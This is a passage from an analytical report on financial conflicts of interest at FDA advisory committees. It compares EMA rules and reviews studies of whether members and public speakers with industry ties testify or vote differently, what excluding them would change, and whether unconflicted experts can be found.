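Some speakers who disclosed a tie said the sponsor had asked them to speak or had paid for their travel or lodging. Others had worked as expert witnesses in cases about how companies marketed opioids, which could bias them against the industry. Six of the ten researchers and public interest groups GAO interviewed were concerned about public speakers' conflicts, and several mentioned companies recruiting patients to speak.

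FDA staff said they have less control over who speaks at the hearing than over members and guests. This is a good reason not to screen speakers, but it does not justify making disclosure optional, since asking each speaker who paid for the trip would take a few seconds and exclude nobody. Banning sponsored travel would be worse, because it could keep away very ill patients who cannot afford the journey.

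### How speakers with ties testify

Speakers with ties to industry are much more likely to support the drug. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a 2026 systematic review, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand found that 25% of public speakers disclosed a financial conflict. The odds ratios for favourable testimony from speakers with conflicts ranged from 3.0 to 6.1. Several studies in the review suggested that conflicts among committee members became less common after the 2007 act, which capped waivers. The review found no such trend among public speakers, whom the cap did not cover.

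An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of supporting the drug are three times as high for speakers with ties as for speakers without them. Odds compare the number who support the drug with the number who do not. Suppose that 75 of every 100 speakers without ties support a drug and 25 do not, which gives odds of 3 to 1. The odds for speakers with ties are then 9 to 1, so 90 of every 100 support it. The increase from 75% to 90% is large, but speakers with ties are not three times as likely to support the drug. For the same odds ratio, the size of the increase depends on how many speakers would have supported the drug anyway.

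| Support among speakers without ties | Support among speakers with ties, odds ratio 3.0 | Support among speakers with ties, odds ratio 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 86% |
| 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% |

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, later analysed 1,481 testimonies over nine years, as PharmaVoice reported. Leah Rand, who led the work, also co-authored the systematic review. Speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of the testimonies. Of all testimonies, 82% supported approval, and speakers with a conflict were 11% more likely to support it.

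The effect in this analysis seems smaller than in the earlier studies. If the 11% is a relative difference, support was about 78% among speakers without a disclosed conflict and 87% among those with one, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.8. If it means 11 percentage points, the odds ratio is about 2.2. Both are below the review's range. Undisclosed ties could be part of the reason, because speakers who did not disclose a payment would count as independent and make the two groups look more alike.

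These figures do not prove that money changes what speakers say. A company can look for patients who did well on its drug and offer to pay for their trip. Those patients may be sincere and would have said the same without the payment. The harm comes from the selection, since patients who had a bad reaction have no sponsor to bring them to the meeting, and those who died cannot testify. A committee that hears ten grateful patients may wrongly conclude that their experience is typical.

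None of this research shows that testimony changes how committees vote. The odds ratios concern what speakers said, and the Mass General Brigham team did not design its analysis to measure the effect on the agency's decisions. Comparing votes at meetings with many and few supportive speakers would not settle the question, because a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment would probably attract both supportive patients and sympathetic votes. The FDA could learn more by asking members to record a provisional view just before the hearing and comparing it with their final vote. The comparison would include members who changed their minds for other reasons during the later discussion, but it would show whether many change their minds at all.

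### Europe's graded roles

*European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, sets many levels of participation between the FDA's two options of recusal and a waiver. What an expert may do depends on the nature of the interest, how long ago it ended and the type of work involved. The policy divides interests into direct ones, such as a job, consulting work or shares, and indirect ones, such as running a company's clinical trial or having a close relative with a direct interest.

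The table gives some of the resulting restrictions for medicines. A rapporteur is the committee member who leads the assessment of a particular medicine.

| Interest in a drug company | Chair of a scientific committee | Rapporteur | Ordinary committee member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares owned now | Barred from all EMA work | Barred from all EMA work | Barred from all EMA work |
| General job that ended within the past three years | Cannot be chair | Cannot lead on the company's medicines | No part in work on the company's medicines |
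| Investigator in a company's trial now | Cannot be chair | Cannot lead on that medicine or others for the same condition | No part in work on that medicine or others for the same condition |
| Close relative with a direct interest now | Gives up the chair when the company's medicines come up | Cannot lead on the company's medicines | No part in work on the company's medicines |
| Company grant to the expert's institution now | Gives up the chair when the company's medicines come up | Cannot lead on the company's medicines | Takes part fully |

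A cancer specialist who is testing a company's breast cancer drug at a hospital can join an EMA committee and work on medicines for other conditions, but must stay out of the assessment of that drug and any other for breast cancer. For ordinary members, the restriction narrows to the drug itself when the trial ends and lasts three more years. If the specialist directly owned even a few shares in the company, they could do no EMA work until they sold them, and the restriction would then end immediately. The FDA would let a member keep up to $15,000 of the sponsor's shares.

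The EMA's strict rules on shares are hard to reconcile with its lenient rules on grants. A member whose research depends on a company's grant to their hospital can vote on that company's medicine, although losing the grant could matter far more to the member than a small fall in the share price. The three-year rule for former employees and consultants is easier to defend, since loyalty to old colleagues may continue after the payments stop.

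EMA's rules used to distinguish more between roles. Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice led the agency to tighten them to remove any doubt about its impartiality, according to its *Revised rules on handling of competing interests published*. EMA's *Handling competing interests* says the 2025 version aligned the restrictions across roles, and experts who join for a single task now face the same rules as committee members. Some differences between advising and deciding remain. For example, a consultant on one drug cannot sit on a scientific committee but can join an advisory group when it discusses medicines for other conditions.

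The EMA also publishes much more than the FDA. It posts each expert's declaration of interests and CV on its website, and committee minutes record the restrictions that applied. Staff check declarations before and after experts take part, and the agency can open a breach of trust procedure against an expert who leaves something out. Members who intend to take a company job must tell the agency immediately, even before signing a contract, and it then excludes them from further work.

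Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reported a warning from EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade federation, that interpreting the rules strictly could worsen shortages of experts as research becomes more specialised. EFPIA's members would benefit from friendlier panels, but the shortage is a plausible risk in rare diseases, where the few people who understand a condition may all have worked on the same trials.

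If only a few people have the necessary knowledge and their interests would normally rule them out, the EMA can invite one of them as an expert witness, who submits written evidence or speaks to the committee. A witness who appears in person may attend only the part of the meeting that the company attends, and the company can question the witness. The witness takes no part in the committee's discussions, deliberations or conclusions. This resembles the FDA's use of guest speakers, but the European rules specify when the witness must leave. The main drawback of the arrangement is that if members misunderstand the evidence after the witness has left, nobody there can correct them.

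## Do members with financial ties vote differently?

Rules on recusal and waivers are based on the idea that a financial tie can change how a member votes. Several teams have tested this by comparing the votes of members with and without ties. Most found small differences, and the teams disagree about the direction of the difference, largely because they defined a tie differently.

### Early studies, 2001 to 2008

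Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and recorded every financial tie that officials had read out. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about members' finances. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting member had a disclosed tie. Only 76 meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific product, and the researchers used one question from each, preferably on whether to approve the drug.

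They recorded whether each tie was to the sponsor or to a competitor. For each meeting, they divided the share of members with ties who voted yes by the share of members without ties who did, then combined the results across meetings into a single figure, the relative risk. A relative risk of 1.10 means that if 60% of members without ties vote yes, 66% of members with ties do. Unanimous meetings cannot contribute to this figure because everyone voted alike, which left 11 meetings with sponsor ties and 18 with competitor ties.

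Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than colleagues without ties to vote for the drug, although approval would normally hurt the competitor. Members with ties to the sponsor seemed less likely to vote for it, but the data were reasonably consistent with their voting yes anywhere from 0.39 to 1.39 times as often as their colleagues (95% confidence interval).

The team also simulated the votes 100,000 times, assuming that ties made no difference and giving each member with a tie the same chance of voting yes as colleagues without ties at that meeting. On this assumption, members with competitor ties should have cast about 30 yes votes in total, and almost certainly no more than 34, but they cast 36. Members with sponsor ties should have cast about eight yes votes and cast six, a gap that chance easily explains. Six votes are very little evidence about sponsors' influence.

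The FDA accepted the calculations but disputed the interpretation. Lurie and colleagues had treated every yes vote as a vote for the industry, while the agency argued that members with ties to a competitor vote against their own interest when they vote yes. It concluded that money was not biasing the votes. The agency was right about the incentives, but as Lurie's team had suggested, a member can be sympathetic to drug companies in general without working out who gains from a particular approval.

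The FDA then hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis on more meetings. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) extended the original data, which Public Citizen shared, to March 2008 and added the committees of two more FDA centres, which cover medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. The sample had 172 votes, 74 of them from the earlier study.

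| Members' tie | Relative risk of a yes vote, Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk of a yes vote, Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) | 0.85 (0.66 to 1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17) | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21) |

With more meetings, every estimate moved closer to 1, and none was statistically significant. In the simulation, members with competitor ties still cast more yes votes than predicted (95 against 82.5). This only weakly confirms the earlier result because the two samples overlap so much. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that members voted in their own financial interests.

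### Recounts without the members who had ties

Both teams recounted the votes without the members who had financial ties. Lurie and colleagues found no meeting at which the majority would have switched sides. Ackerley and colleagues found seven changes in the 139 meetings where a member had a financial tie, four less favourable to the product and three more favourable. In six of the seven, a majority became an even split or an even split became a majority.

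The only outright reversal concerned FluMist, a nasal spray flu vaccine. In May 2007 a committee voted 9 to 6 that its benefits exceeded its risks for children between one and five with no history of wheezing. Without the members who had financial ties, most votes would have been no, so at least four of the nine yes votes must have come from those members.

*An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest* (Golec, Cooper and Choi, 2013), a report for the Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University, provides a third recount, of votes on 236 drugs and biological products from 1997 to 2007. Removing all members with financial ties would have changed five results, three of them in the product's favour. Removing only those with ties to the sponsor would have changed none.

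| Recount | Votes recounted | Results changed | Outright reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues, 2001 to 2004 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Ackerley and colleagues, 2001 to 2008 | 139 | 7 | 1 |
| Golec and colleagues, 1997 to 2007 | 236 | 5 | 1 |

The rows are not quite comparable because Golec and colleagues included votes at which no member had a tie. Their outright reversal was also in the opposite direction from FluMist's, since members with ties had helped reject a product that the other members would have backed.

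Changes in a vote's margin can overstate bias, because removing two members from a 12–0 vote shrinks the margin whatever their reasons for voting yes. In the 2006 study, removing members with ties made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but many of these votes were unanimous. When Ackerley and colleagues dropped the unanimous meetings and removed only members with sponsor ties, the margin became less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

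One famous meeting, in 2005, does not fit this reassuring pattern. The FDA asked a committee about the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers that included Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn the year before. According to figures that Lurie and colleagues cite, members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the votes of members with ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

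The painkiller meeting took place during the period the 2009 study covered, but FluMist is the only such reversal in its recount. The consultants may have left the meeting out because they excluded meetings on general issues, or they may have chosen a different question from it. Either way, their rules for choosing votes left out the clearest known case of members with ties deciding a result.

### Ties to the sponsor alone

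Neither early study separated members whose only tie was to the sponsor from members who also had ties to its competitors. The FDA gave Ackerley and colleagues details of 39 waivers that involved a sponsor, and 13 of those also involved a competitor. A member who consults for both companies has interests on both sides of the vote, so grouping that member with those paid only by the sponsor could hide a bias.

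Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, made this separation. She is the same researcher as Genevieve Kanter, who later studied patient representatives' links to charities. Her data covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes vote while holding the other recorded factors constant.

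Her central finding is that members with exclusive ties, meaning financial ties to the sponsor and to none of its competitors, had 1.49 times the odds of voting for the sponsor that members without ties had. If ties made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). She found no detectable bias among members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48).

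The effect was by far the largest among members who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Companies pay the outside experts on these boards for advice, often on how to develop or present a drug. These members had 4.97 times the odds of voting for the sponsor (p = 0.005).

Converting these odds into probabilities again requires a baseline, here the share of yes votes among members without ties. Golec and colleagues, whose data cover almost the same period, put that share at 62.3%. The table also gives the results for a contested drug and a popular one.

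| Yes votes among members without ties | Exclusive tie to the sponsor | Ties to the sponsor and competitors | Advisory board for the sponsor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 54% | 83% |
| 62.3% (average) | 71% | 66% | 89% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% | 98% |

For an average drug, an exclusive financial tie to the sponsor adds about nine percentage points to the likelihood that a member votes for approval, and serving on the sponsor's advisory board adds about 27. Kanter similarly told a conference panel that members with a financial tie to the sponsor may be 10 points more likely to vote for approval, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

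These figures are imprecise. For an average drug, working back from the p-values gives approximate 95% ranges of 63% to 78% for the 71% figure and 73% to 96% for the 89% figure. If the second figure is really near 73%, an exclusive tie makes almost no difference. The number of votes also overstates the evidence, because each member voted about 11 times on average, often on several questions about the same drug. Someone who thinks a drug works will probably answer yes to most of them.

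The evidence for a difference between exclusive and mixed ties is also weaker than the headline result. Pham-Kanter showed that exclusive ties are associated with more yes votes and did not show this for mixed ties, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The range for members with mixed ties runs from about 56% to 74%, which includes the 71% estimate for members with exclusive ties.

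*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release from the Milbank Quarterly, which published the study, also links higher odds of a yes vote to owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it alone. It does not include consulting, which made up 34% of all ties, among the types linked to higher odds. Members who had received honoraria (fees for talks or similar work) from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties. With this many kinds of tie tested, a few will look important by chance, so the advisory board result, which has a much lower p-value, deserves more trust than the others.

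There are good reasons to expect this pattern. An expert with a single client has more to lose than one with several, who does not depend on any one client and may annoy one by voting yes for another. Advisory board members also help with the company's plans, perhaps for the drug under review, and people tend to defend work they helped design.

Golec and colleagues, however, did not find a sponsor effect in largely the same meetings, using 5,719 votes on drugs and biological products from 1997 to 2012. They estimated that a sponsor tie raised the odds of a yes vote by 23%, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). When they compared members voting on the same drug, the odds ratio fell to 0.91. This test is stricter because it rules out the possibility that experts with ties happened to sit on committees that saw better drugs. But their model had no separate category for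 exclusive ties, so it did not test Pham-Kanter's finding directly.

### What counts as a tie, and who has one

Each study's results depend on how the researchers defined a tie. Golec and colleagues counted only interests serious enough to need a waiver and placed everyone else in the comparison group. Members with ties voted yes 64.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for members without them. Among scientific experts, the gap was 1.6 percentage points.

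The gap was much larger among patient and consumer representatives. Patient representatives with ties voted yes 85.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those without. For consumer representatives, the figures were 69.0% and 55.9%. The percentages for representatives with ties are based on only about 40 votes. The waiver measure also leaves out the ties that Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, in which industry funds a charity linked to the representative rather than the representative personally. Golec's team probably counted some representatives with such ties as having none.

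Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak positive relation between financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure of ties. When they used a broader measure, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval, and the relation was statistically significant.

A likely reason for the change of sign is that the two measures cover different people. The narrow measure covers members with a current interest in a company the meeting could affect. A broader measure also covers people with looser connections to the industry, many of whom will be leading specialists, because companies seek them out. If leading specialists are harder to convince, a broad measure of ties will partly measure scepticism. Pham-Kanter's result for honoraria is consistent with this, since members paid by several companies,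 who are in demand as speakers, were less inclined to vote yes.

Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, including expertise, drove their votes than that financial ties did. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also lists links with advocacy groups among these characteristics. Cooper and Golec also found that after the 2007 act limited waivers, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and members voted for approval more often. If ties had been pushing votes towards approval, removing most of the members who had them should have lowered the approval rate.

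The 2007 act also required the FDA to send drugs with new active ingredients to a committee or explain why it had not. Golec and colleagues show that the number of votes rose to about twice the usual level in 2008, 2009 and 2010. Some of the extra drugs were probably easy cases that the agency would earlier have approved without consulting a committee, and easy cases attract yes votes from experts and non-experts alike.

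The FDA keeps appearance authorizations private, so outside researchers count the members who received them as having no tie. If members with appearance issues do lean towards the sponsor, this makes the effect of financial ties look smaller than it is. In 2017 Xu and colleagues published a study of how appearance issues relate to votes. One of them, Lurie, had worked at the FDA by then and now heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group. Lurie cited the study in the group's testimony asking the FDA to disclose these relationships (CSPI, 2024). Until the agency does so, nobody outside it can repeat the analysis.

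In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Camara and Kyle collected data on financial ties from disclosures in members' scientific papers and from interests reported directly to the government, rather than relying on the FDA's announcements. They also recorded each member's degrees, age, field and publications. Members with ties published more and received more research grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research.

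Camara and Kyle then estimated a model of voting that separates skill from bias. In such a model, skill is how well a member can tell a good drug from a bad one, and bias is how readily the member votes yes on the same evidence. A skilled but biased member may still be right more often than an impartial member who misreads the data. Camara and Kyle found that members with ties were more likely to vote yes and were also more skilled, and that removing the ties would change the probability of a yes vote only slightly.

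Cooper and Golec, like Camara and Kyle, found more expertise among members with ties. However, Cooper and Golec's broader measure of ties was associated with fewer yes votes, while the ties that Camara and Kyle collected were associated with more. Both results could be right if the measures cover different relationships, but they do not support a single claim about how members with ties vote.

Properly separating skill from bias would require knowing which votes were correct. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks*, judged votes against the FDA's eventual decisions. Members with ties were around 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve a drug, which Golec and Cooper took as a sign of good judgement. But disagreeing with an approval means voting no, which a member biased towards yes would seldom do, so the result could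 reflect either good judgement or leniency. The FDA also sees the committee's vote before it decides, so its decision is a poor independent test.

The researchers also used the stock market, on the theory that a recommendation investors did not expect might be a mistake. Members with and without ties were equally likely to vote against what investors expected. However, investors can find out who sits on a committee and may allow for any bias when they predict its vote.

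A study of drugs approved between 1986 and 2009, which Golec and colleagues summarise, measured later safety problems instead. Drugs reviewed by a committee were less likely to need a prominent warning or safety alert afterwards, but problems were more common when the committee included members with financial ties. This measure is closer to what patients care about, but it could still mislead, because risky new classes of drug may need specialists who have worked with the few companies developing them.

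### Selection or influence

Companies choose whom to pay, so even a reliable link between ties and votes would not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Suppose a heart specialist finds the early results for a new drug convincing and says so at conferences. The company invites the specialist to join its advisory board, and two years later the specialist votes for approval. The specialist would have voted the same way without the fee. This selection effect should be strongest among advisory board members, since a company has little reason to ask for guidance from someone who thinks its drug is useless. It surely accounts for some of the 4.97 odds ratio.

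If companies hired people who like new drugs in general, members with ties to several companies should also vote yes more often than members without ties. Pham-Kanter could not detect such a difference. Selection for general enthusiasm therefore seems an unlikely explanation, provided the contrast between exclusive and mixed ties is real. Companies may still have chosen people who already believed in one particular drug.

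A better test would compare each member's votes on a company's drugs before and after the company first paid them, and their votes on other companies' drugs in the same years. If a member's votes changed only after the payment, and only on that company's drugs, the change would be hard to attribute to prior opinion. The sample would be small, though, because few members vote on several products from one company, and fewer still start working for it between those votes.

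How much the difference matters depends on the purpose of the vote. If the FDA wants to know what experts without a stake think, it should discount the specialist's vote in either case. But if companies mainly hire sincere supporters, excluding them also removes honest opinions, and the remaining members will look more sceptical than the field as a whole.

The studies also don't show what would happen without conflict rules, because the FDA recused the people with the largest conflicts before they could vote. Lurie and colleagues counted 22 recusals in the four years they studied, mostly before 2002. The transcripts include reasons for only four, and one of those members had invented a competing product. Other people with conflicts will have declined an invitation to serve or never received one. We would expect to find little bias among the people who passed the screening whether the screening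 worked or was unnecessary.

Most of the ties in the data were small. Ackerley and colleagues found that 83% of the consulting arrangements they recorded were worth $10,000 or less, and some interests were so minor that they needed no waiver. Their analysis nonetheless treated every tie alike, so a $3,000 fee counted as much as one above $50,000. Golec and colleagues repeated their own analysis with dollar amounts and got nearly identical results, but the median consulting tie was only $5,000 and the median shareholding $15,000. These amounts are too small to show how a very large interest would affect votes.

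Members also influence one another. If a respected specialist with a tie to the sponsor persuades three colleagues, all four vote yes. Comparing members with and without ties would then show no difference, and a recount without the members who have ties would remove only one of the four votes. Researchers have looked for this influence by testing whether committees with a higher share of members with ties vote more favourably. Golec and colleagues found a weak positive correlation for sponsor ties, 0.098 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, with a p-value of 0.13. Ackerley and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.12, which disappeared when they left out unanimous votes. But successful persuasion would appear in unanimous votes, so leaving them out may also remove the effect.

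Some members may also overcorrect. An official reads their conflict aloud before the discussion, and a member who wants to look independent might vote no on a drug they would otherwise support. Golec and colleagues raise this as one reason permanent members voted almost the same with or without a tie, while temporary members with ties voted yes 67.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for those without. Temporary members usually come for a single meeting and have less of a reputation on the committee to protect.

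The researchers had interests too. Lurie's employer campaigned against conflicts on the committees, the FDA paid for the 2009 study of its own committees, and the board overseeing the Searle institute included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Each study's conclusions suited its backer. That does not mean anyone slanted the results, and Lurie's team published the recount that most weakened its own case. But all the researchers chose which votes and ties to count, and with differences this small, those choices can decide whether a result is statistically significant.

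### What the 2026 review found

Gentilini and colleagues searched three medical databases for peer-reviewed studies up to November 2024. Their review, which also covered public speakers' testimony, included 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 on committee activity from 1997 to 2022. Two reviewers independently extracted the data and assessed each study's quality with a standard checklist. Some studies reported that voting members had conflicts at 15% of meetings, others at more than 70%.

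Gentilini and colleagues judged the evidence on whether ties affect members' votes to be mixed, with some studies finding no significant association. That is fair, but the evidence does not amount to 18 separate tests. Some of the studies measured only how common conflicts were, and others were narrow in scope. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) covered only the committee for gastrointestinal drugs. The main vote studies also reuse the same meetings. A drug committee vote from 2003 could appear in the work of Lurie, Ackerley, Pham-Kanter and Golec, so agreement among three of them is closer to one result than to three.

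The review included only peer-reviewed work, which ruled out the 2009 consultancy report and the Searle institute's reports, all of which found little or no bias. It also relied on medical databases, which are more likely to miss work in economics journals, where Cooper and Golec published. A broader search would probably have made the review somewhat more sceptical of the case against members with ties without changing its overall conclusion, since Pham-Kanter's exclusive-tie result would remain the strongest evidence of bias.

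Researchers will not soon have enough new votes to settle the question. Golec and colleagues collected 663 votes by members with ties over 16 years, nearly all from before the 2007 act took effect. They found only four such members in 2012. At the rate GAO counted waivers on the non-opioid drug committees between 2018 and 2024, collecting as many votes again would take about 80 years. Publishing appearance authorizations, which are now more common than waivers, would give researchers more votes to study.

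## What excluding members with ties changes and what it costs

Excluding a member with a financial tie changes a committee's recommendation only when the vote is close, and it changes what happens to the drug only if the FDA would have followed that vote. However the vote turns out, the agency must find a replacement for each expert it excludes or hold the meeting with an empty seat.

### When exclusion changes a result

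Suppose that *y* members vote for a drug and *n* vote against it, and that *a* of the yes votes and *b* of the no votes come from members with ties. The drug has a majority if *y* is greater than *n*. Without the members who have ties, it would have *y − a* votes for and *n − b* against, so it loses its majority when

*y − a ≤ n − b*

Rearranging gives *a − b ≥ y − n*, so yes votes from members with ties must outnumber their no votes by at least the winning margin.

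Excluding two members with ties cannot change the outcome of an 8–5 vote in favor of a drug, because the drug would still win 6–5 if both had voted yes. In a 7–6 vote, excluding one member with a tie can remove the majority. The vote becomes 6–6 if that member voted yes, but the drug still wins 7–5 if the member voted no.

For exclusion to reverse the 9–6 vote on FluMist, members with ties had to cast four more yes votes than no votes, one more than the margin. Exclusion can also create a yes majority if the members with ties mostly voted no, as it would have in some of the recounts.

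The same arithmetic applies to the peptide meeting of July 2026, where three substances passed by eight votes to six. More than half a dozen panelists had peptide businesses. If two more of them voted yes than no on a substance, excluding them would have made that vote a tie. Counting their votes in the transcript would show whether this happened.

### The average effect on the margin

Officials writing a conflict rule do not know how future members will vote, so they have to work with averages. Suppose a member without a tie votes yes with probability *p*, and a member with a tie votes yes with probability *p + d*. A yes vote adds one to the margin and a no vote subtracts one, so a member without a tie contributes 2*p* − 1 on average, and a member with a tie contributes 2(*p + d*) − 1, which is 2*d* more. If *t* members of the panel have ties, those ties shift the margin by an average of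 2*td* votes.

The table uses three values of *d* from the vote studies, all for an average drug. It compares a 13-member panel that has two members with ties to a six-member panel that has three. Thirteen is a normal size for a drug committee, as Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a median of 15 voting members in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. Six is closer to the size of a small company board.

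| Extra likelihood of a yes vote (*d*) | 13 members, two with ties | Six members, three with ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 points (overall gap in Golec and colleagues' data) | 0.10 votes | 0.16 votes |
| 9 points (exclusive tie to the sponsor) | 0.36 votes | 0.54 votes |
| 27 points (advisory board for the sponsor alone) | 1.08 votes | 1.62 votes |

The middle row, from Pham-Kanter's central finding, is the most reasonable guess for an ordinary exclusive tie. The shift is about a third of a vote on the larger panel, or 3% of its voters, and about half a vote on the smaller one, or 9%.

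A shift of a fraction of a vote matters most when opinion is evenly divided. Suppose members without ties are as likely to vote yes as no, and an exclusive tie raises the chance of a yes vote to 60%. If members vote independently, the 13-member panel's chance of backing the drug rises from 50% to about 55%. The six-member panel's chance rises from 34% to 44%, starting lower because a 3–3 split is not a majority. For a drug that 90% of experts support, the ties would change almost no results.

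These figures assume the FDA replaces excluded members with people who have no ties. Recounts leave the seats empty, which exaggerates the effect. Removing two members who each vote yes 71% of the time cuts the average margin by 0.84 votes. Only 0.36 of that comes from their ties, and the rest from having two fewer voters on a panel that leans towards yes.

### How closely the FDA follows the vote

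Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committee recommendations with the FDA's final actions for all 376 voting meetings from 2008 through 2015. The FDA went against its committees 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was more restrictive than the committee, after a favourable vote, and in the rest it was less restrictive, after an unfavourable one.

The pattern was the reverse on safety questions. According to RAPS, the FDA departed from the committee's advice in 13 of the 27 meetings on safety actions, such as new warnings. In 12 of those 13, it did not take the recommended action within a year. If the FDA is late both to approve drugs and to add warnings, it may be slow rather than cautious.

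The length of the follow-up supports that reading. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and tracks the FDA's decisions one year after each vote and again in November 2022. The table shows how often the decision on a new drug matched the vote.

| Committee vote on a new drug | FDA decision matched after one year | FDA decision matched by November 2022 |
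|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes superseded by a later vote on the same drug. After one year, 22 drugs with a favourable vote were still unapproved, and the FDA had approved eight despite an unfavourable one. The FDA was therefore more restrictive than the committee in 73% of disagreements, almost exactly the share Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022, only five drugs with a favourable vote lacked approval, while 20 with an unfavourable vote had it, so the FDA was less restrictive in 80% of disagreements. Many of those 20 approvals came years after the vote, when there may have been new evidence, so not all of them count as overruling the committee.

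An unfavourable vote is still a serious setback. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Weak applications attract unfavourable votes and would take longer anyway, so the vote may not have caused the whole delay.

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rate of agreement: the FDA finds its advisers persuasive, the advisers anticipate its decision, or the agency assembles committees that favour the decision it wants. Excluding a member with a tie would change a decision only in the first case. If the FDA had followed every recommendation at the overall rate Zhang and colleagues found, the seven results that changed in its 2009 recount would have altered about 4% of decisions at meetings where a member had a tie. The true figure is probably lower, because exclusion is most likely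 to change the result when a committee is divided, and Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees.

The study found no association between members' conflicts and disagreement with the FDA. If ties regularly led committees to wrong conclusions and the agency's reviewers noticed, there should have been more disagreement at meetings where members had ties. The result is less reassuring if the reviewers did not notice.

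### Finding experts without ties

Drug companies and the FDA want advice from the same people, which McComas et al. (2005) call the "shared pool" dilemma. In 2007 the FDA commissioned Eastern Research Group, the consultancy that later repeated the vote analysis, to find out how severe the problem was. The resulting report was *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007).

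The consultants scored 124 standing members on years of experience, years of clinical practice, publications and citations. They rescaled each measure from 0 for the lowest member to 1 for the highest, then averaged the four. Members with waivers scored 0.40 on average and those without scored 0.31, a gap equivalent to about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications. But the size of a member's financial interest was unrelated to their score, so the FDA could exclude the members with the largest interests without disproportionately losing its most distinguished ones.

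The index measures eminence. A statistician with 400 papers is not necessarily better than one with 100 at spotting a flaw in a particular trial. Seniority also brings both publications and offers of consulting work.

The consultants then tried to replace the 17 members who had received waivers for four meetings, on cancer drugs, a weight-loss pill, a multiple sclerosis drug and asthma inhalers. They searched publication databases for about 88 hours and found 70 candidates, whose average score was 0.54. FDA staff checked the candidates' published papers for financial disclosures. They found 32 candidates with direct conflicts, five whose work had indirect company support, 30 who had declared no conflicts and three with no information. The 30 who had declared no conflicts could fill every vacated seat except one of the two in pharmacology.

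Ackerley and colleagues nonetheless concluded that building panels without conflicts was "speculative". They expected recruitment and screening to cost much more than they did at the time, saw a risk of delayed decisions, and thought the FDA might not always match the specialised knowledge of its existing committees. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. Its *Despite Official Spin, Report Shows FDA Can Easily Find Experts Without Conflicts* argued that there were nearly two unconflicted experts for every seat, that they were better qualified than the people the FDA had chosen, and that one official could have replaced the conflicted members of each committee in a week.

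The consultants' check of their method helps decide between them. They applied the same literature search to the 17 members with waivers, who all had known conflicts, and found that three had declared none in their papers. If the candidates left out conflicts at the same rate, about nine of the 30 who declared none probably had them, which leaves roughly 21 people for 17 seats. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 members, but it suggests that the consumer group was right about the overall numbers and too optimistic about the margin for error.

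The shortage also varies by field. Neurology had ten apparently unconflicted candidates for five seats, while endocrinology, asthma and clinical pharmacology each had one candidate for one seat. If the only candidate in one of those fields had an undeclared conflict or refused to serve, the seat would be empty. Nobody asked any of the 70 whether they would serve.

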